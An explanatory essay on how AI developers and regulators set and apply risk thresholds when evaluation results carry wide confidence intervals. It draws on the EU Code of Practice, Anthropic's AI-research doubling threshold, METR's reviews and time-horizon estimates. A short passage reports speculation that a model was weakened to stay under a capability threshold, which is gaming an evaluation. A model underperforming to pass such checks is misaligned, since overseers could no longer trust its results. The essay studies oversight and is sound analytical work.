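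The Code puts the burden of proof on developers but lets them decide how much proof is enough. It does not set a failure rate, a confidence level or a size for the margin, and developers may express a risk estimate in words, such as "moderate". Suppose two developers each set a 95% success threshold and each have a system that failed 2 of 100 tests. One adds a 2-point margin to the threshold and releases its system because the point estimate of 98% is above 97%. The other requires the lower confidence bound to reach 95%, which it does not, so it holds its system back. Both could argue that they followed Measure 4.1.

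Developers face some outside control because they have to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for each release, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. But the Code is voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to the legal information service Lexis+, the third draft also removed key performance indicators to give developers more flexibility in how they met the Code's aims.

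### Where regulators use numbers

Levy and Perl reviewed the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk management framework, China's rules and the Council of Europe's AI convention, and concluded in early 2026 that no major framework specified an acceptable level of risk in measurable terms. The AI Act's well-known threshold of 10²⁵ training operations determines which models are presumed to pose systemic risk, not how often they may fail.

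Levy and Perl contrast this with aviation, where the guideline ARP 4754 ranks each aircraft function by how critical it is and gives it an acceptable failure probability. The limit for flight control is one failure in a billion hours, which no feasible test can confirm, so certifiers depend heavily on a second standard, DO-178, which governs how engineers write, trace and check the software. Certifiers therefore don't accept software by comparing the numerical limit with a confidence interval from tests.

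Evaluations of medical devices, including some AI systems, come closer to requiring that the lower bound exceed the threshold. The IDx-DR eye-screening device, for example, passed its trial because its lower bounds exceeded values set in advance.

Such a limit is easier to set for an eye-screening device than for a general-purpose model. The device has one task and a defined group of patients, and specialists can establish the right answer in most cases. A general-purpose model would need separate limits for many uses, and there is no agreed way to measure the rate of some harms.

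### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

The leading developers publish frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to extra safeguards. Most of the thresholds in these frameworks describe a capability in words, so there is no number to compare with either end of an interval.

In the system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, two versions of the same model, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of a threshold called CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it can in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

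OpenAI took a stronger step in August, when it paused parts of the development of its Astra model after the model crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as "not reached". FutureSearch thinks Google DeepMind is well short of them, so this was not a borderline case.

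| Threshold | Numerical? | What the developer compared with it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI research speed | Yes, a doubling | A central estimate just below 2 | Declared not met in August, and met in November because of expected progress |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | No | An overall judgement | Release with the existing safeguards |
| OpenAI: critical cybersecurity | No, a named level | Internal evaluations | A pause in parts of development |
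| Google DeepMind: machine-learning research | No, named levels | A verdict of "not reached" | No borderline result to resolve |

When a threshold is stated in words, more data may not settle a dispute. Mowshowitz reports that in one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. The 95% Wilson interval for that share is 57% to 93%. On a test of hacking skill, the model succeeded on 341 of 869 tasks, or 39% ± 3 points. The hacking score is much more precise but no easier to interpret, because there was no stated score that would cross the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict on biology but asks what result would have changed it.

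Similar problems affect judgements of probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Misalignment here means that a model has harmful aims of its own. Four lines of evidence support the claim: two make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely".

Suppose a reader takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 40%. If the four lines of evidence are independent and the reader began with even odds, the combined probability is about 3%. If they all reflect the same evidence, it could be as high as 20%. Both figures are consistent with the wording, but 20% would be alarming for a harm this severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's overall rating for this kind of risk rose from "very low"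 in February to "low" in August, but without numbers, readers can't tell how large the increase was.

### An estimate just below two

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is numerical, and the evidence straddles it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which Anthropic's AI enables the company to make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

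In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that exceeding 2 seemed "plausible". METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

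METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data that few outsiders had seen. According to the main result, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

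A high value is the bad result here, so a rule that requires proof of safety would need the upper end of the interval to be below 2. The upper end is 2.8, so Anthropic would have to act as if it had crossed the threshold. A rule based on the point estimate would require no action, because the estimate is below 2. A rule that requires proof of danger would also require no action, because the lower end is 1.5.

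Mowshowitz also cites an estimated speed-up of 1.88 from the discussion of Mythos 5.2, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits of the trend, the speed-up was at least 2. If that share is treated as a rough probability, acting as if the threshold has not been crossed is the better choice only if missing a crossing is less than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm would mean strengthening security somewhat early. A missed crossing would mean inadequate security at a company whose AI is rapidly improving its own successors, which few people would consider only twice as bad.

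The verdict also depends on whether the threshold applies to the whole speed-up or only to the part due to AI. According to 80,000 Hours, METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. Counting only that part lowers the estimate from 1.9 to about 1.7, and the upper end of the interval from 2.8 to about 2.4. The interval still includes 2, but the case that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is weaker.

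In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had crossed what it called an early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high, which is also a good reason to treat a borderline result on such a threshold as a crossing.

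When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it still said it believed that its use of the model did not double the pace of its research. The next day, Mowshowitz writes, Anthropic stated in an update to its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company observes or expects enough acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models.

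### Who holds the evidence

If outsiders have to prove that a system is dangerous, they need the evidence, and most of it belongs to the developer. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, but in the public version it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but other outsiders then have to rely on METR's judgement.

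Developers can also present weak evidence as reassurance. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, whereas the IDx-DR researchers' worst-case analysis counted every missing reference grading against the device. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged later.

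### A time horizon of 5 to 66 hours

That review covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR had estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Suppose an evaluator would be concerned about a model that could complete 40-hour tasks, equivalent to a working week, half the time. The estimate is below that threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it. If the uncertainty above the estimate follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 8% chance that the true time horizon exceeds 40 hours. Treating the model as safe would then be right only if missing a dangerous model were less than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

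Even the 66 hours is not a firm limit, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, as Understanding AI notes. METR's Joel Becker said the organisation was "increasingly nervous" about the measurements it was publishing, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It cited its evaluation results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This was reasonable, since a model able to do so would probably have left visible signs in the months after its release. But the developer has to decide before release, when that kind of evidence is not available.

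METR gave its verdict on Mythos 5.2 in words, saying it was uncertain but thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic. Under a proof-of-safety rule, "unlikely" has the same weakness as a very high upper bound, because it does not show that the risk is below any particular limit.

### The dispute over fixed numbers

Supporters of explicit limits want developers and regulators to face the choice openly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept and sets a definite trigger for stronger precautions. Mowshowitz complains that under the current frameworks, developers collect a great deal of data and then decide by feel. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions but doubts that it will catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

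Critics also worry that thresholds will move. In its August report, Anthropic changed the thresholds for both AI research and biological and chemical weapons while assessing models against them. A revision can make a threshold clearer or stricter, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to avoid a bad result. A developer could remove the suspicion by publishing its verdict under both the old and new wording.

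A common objection to fixed limits is that they give false precision. No available data can distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2.03, yet a strict limit of 2 treats them differently. The limit is a poor guide to danger when differences are that small, but it has to be set somewhere, and a rule that specifies which end of the interval must satisfy it accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate.

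Another objection is that developers will game a numerical limit. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic may have weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep the speed-up below 2, noting that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. That is speculation, since a developer could have other reasons for the difference. If it were true, the limit would have made the released model less capable, which is partly what such a limit is for, but it would not have reduced the risk inside the company if staff went on using the stronger version. Developers can also game wording such as "replacing rare expert talent" by interpreting it narrowly, which outsiders would find harder to detect.

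Fixed numbers can also become outdated. The chairs who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the limit of 10²⁵ training operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the limit and consider others based on capability. A limit on harm should last longer than one on computing power, because the amount of harm people will tolerate changes more slowly than the cost of training a model.

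Developers currently set most of these limits themselves. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so the policy works only if people trust the company. Levy and Perl would have a public authority set the acceptable failure rate, a decision they say would directly affect civil liability. This would give the people exposed to the harm some say in the limit through their government. But the authority would know less about the models than the developers, and could easily choose a limit that no test can check. It would also have to set the confidence level and the default for an inconclusive result, because a developer free to choose those could meet almost any limit with a small enough test.
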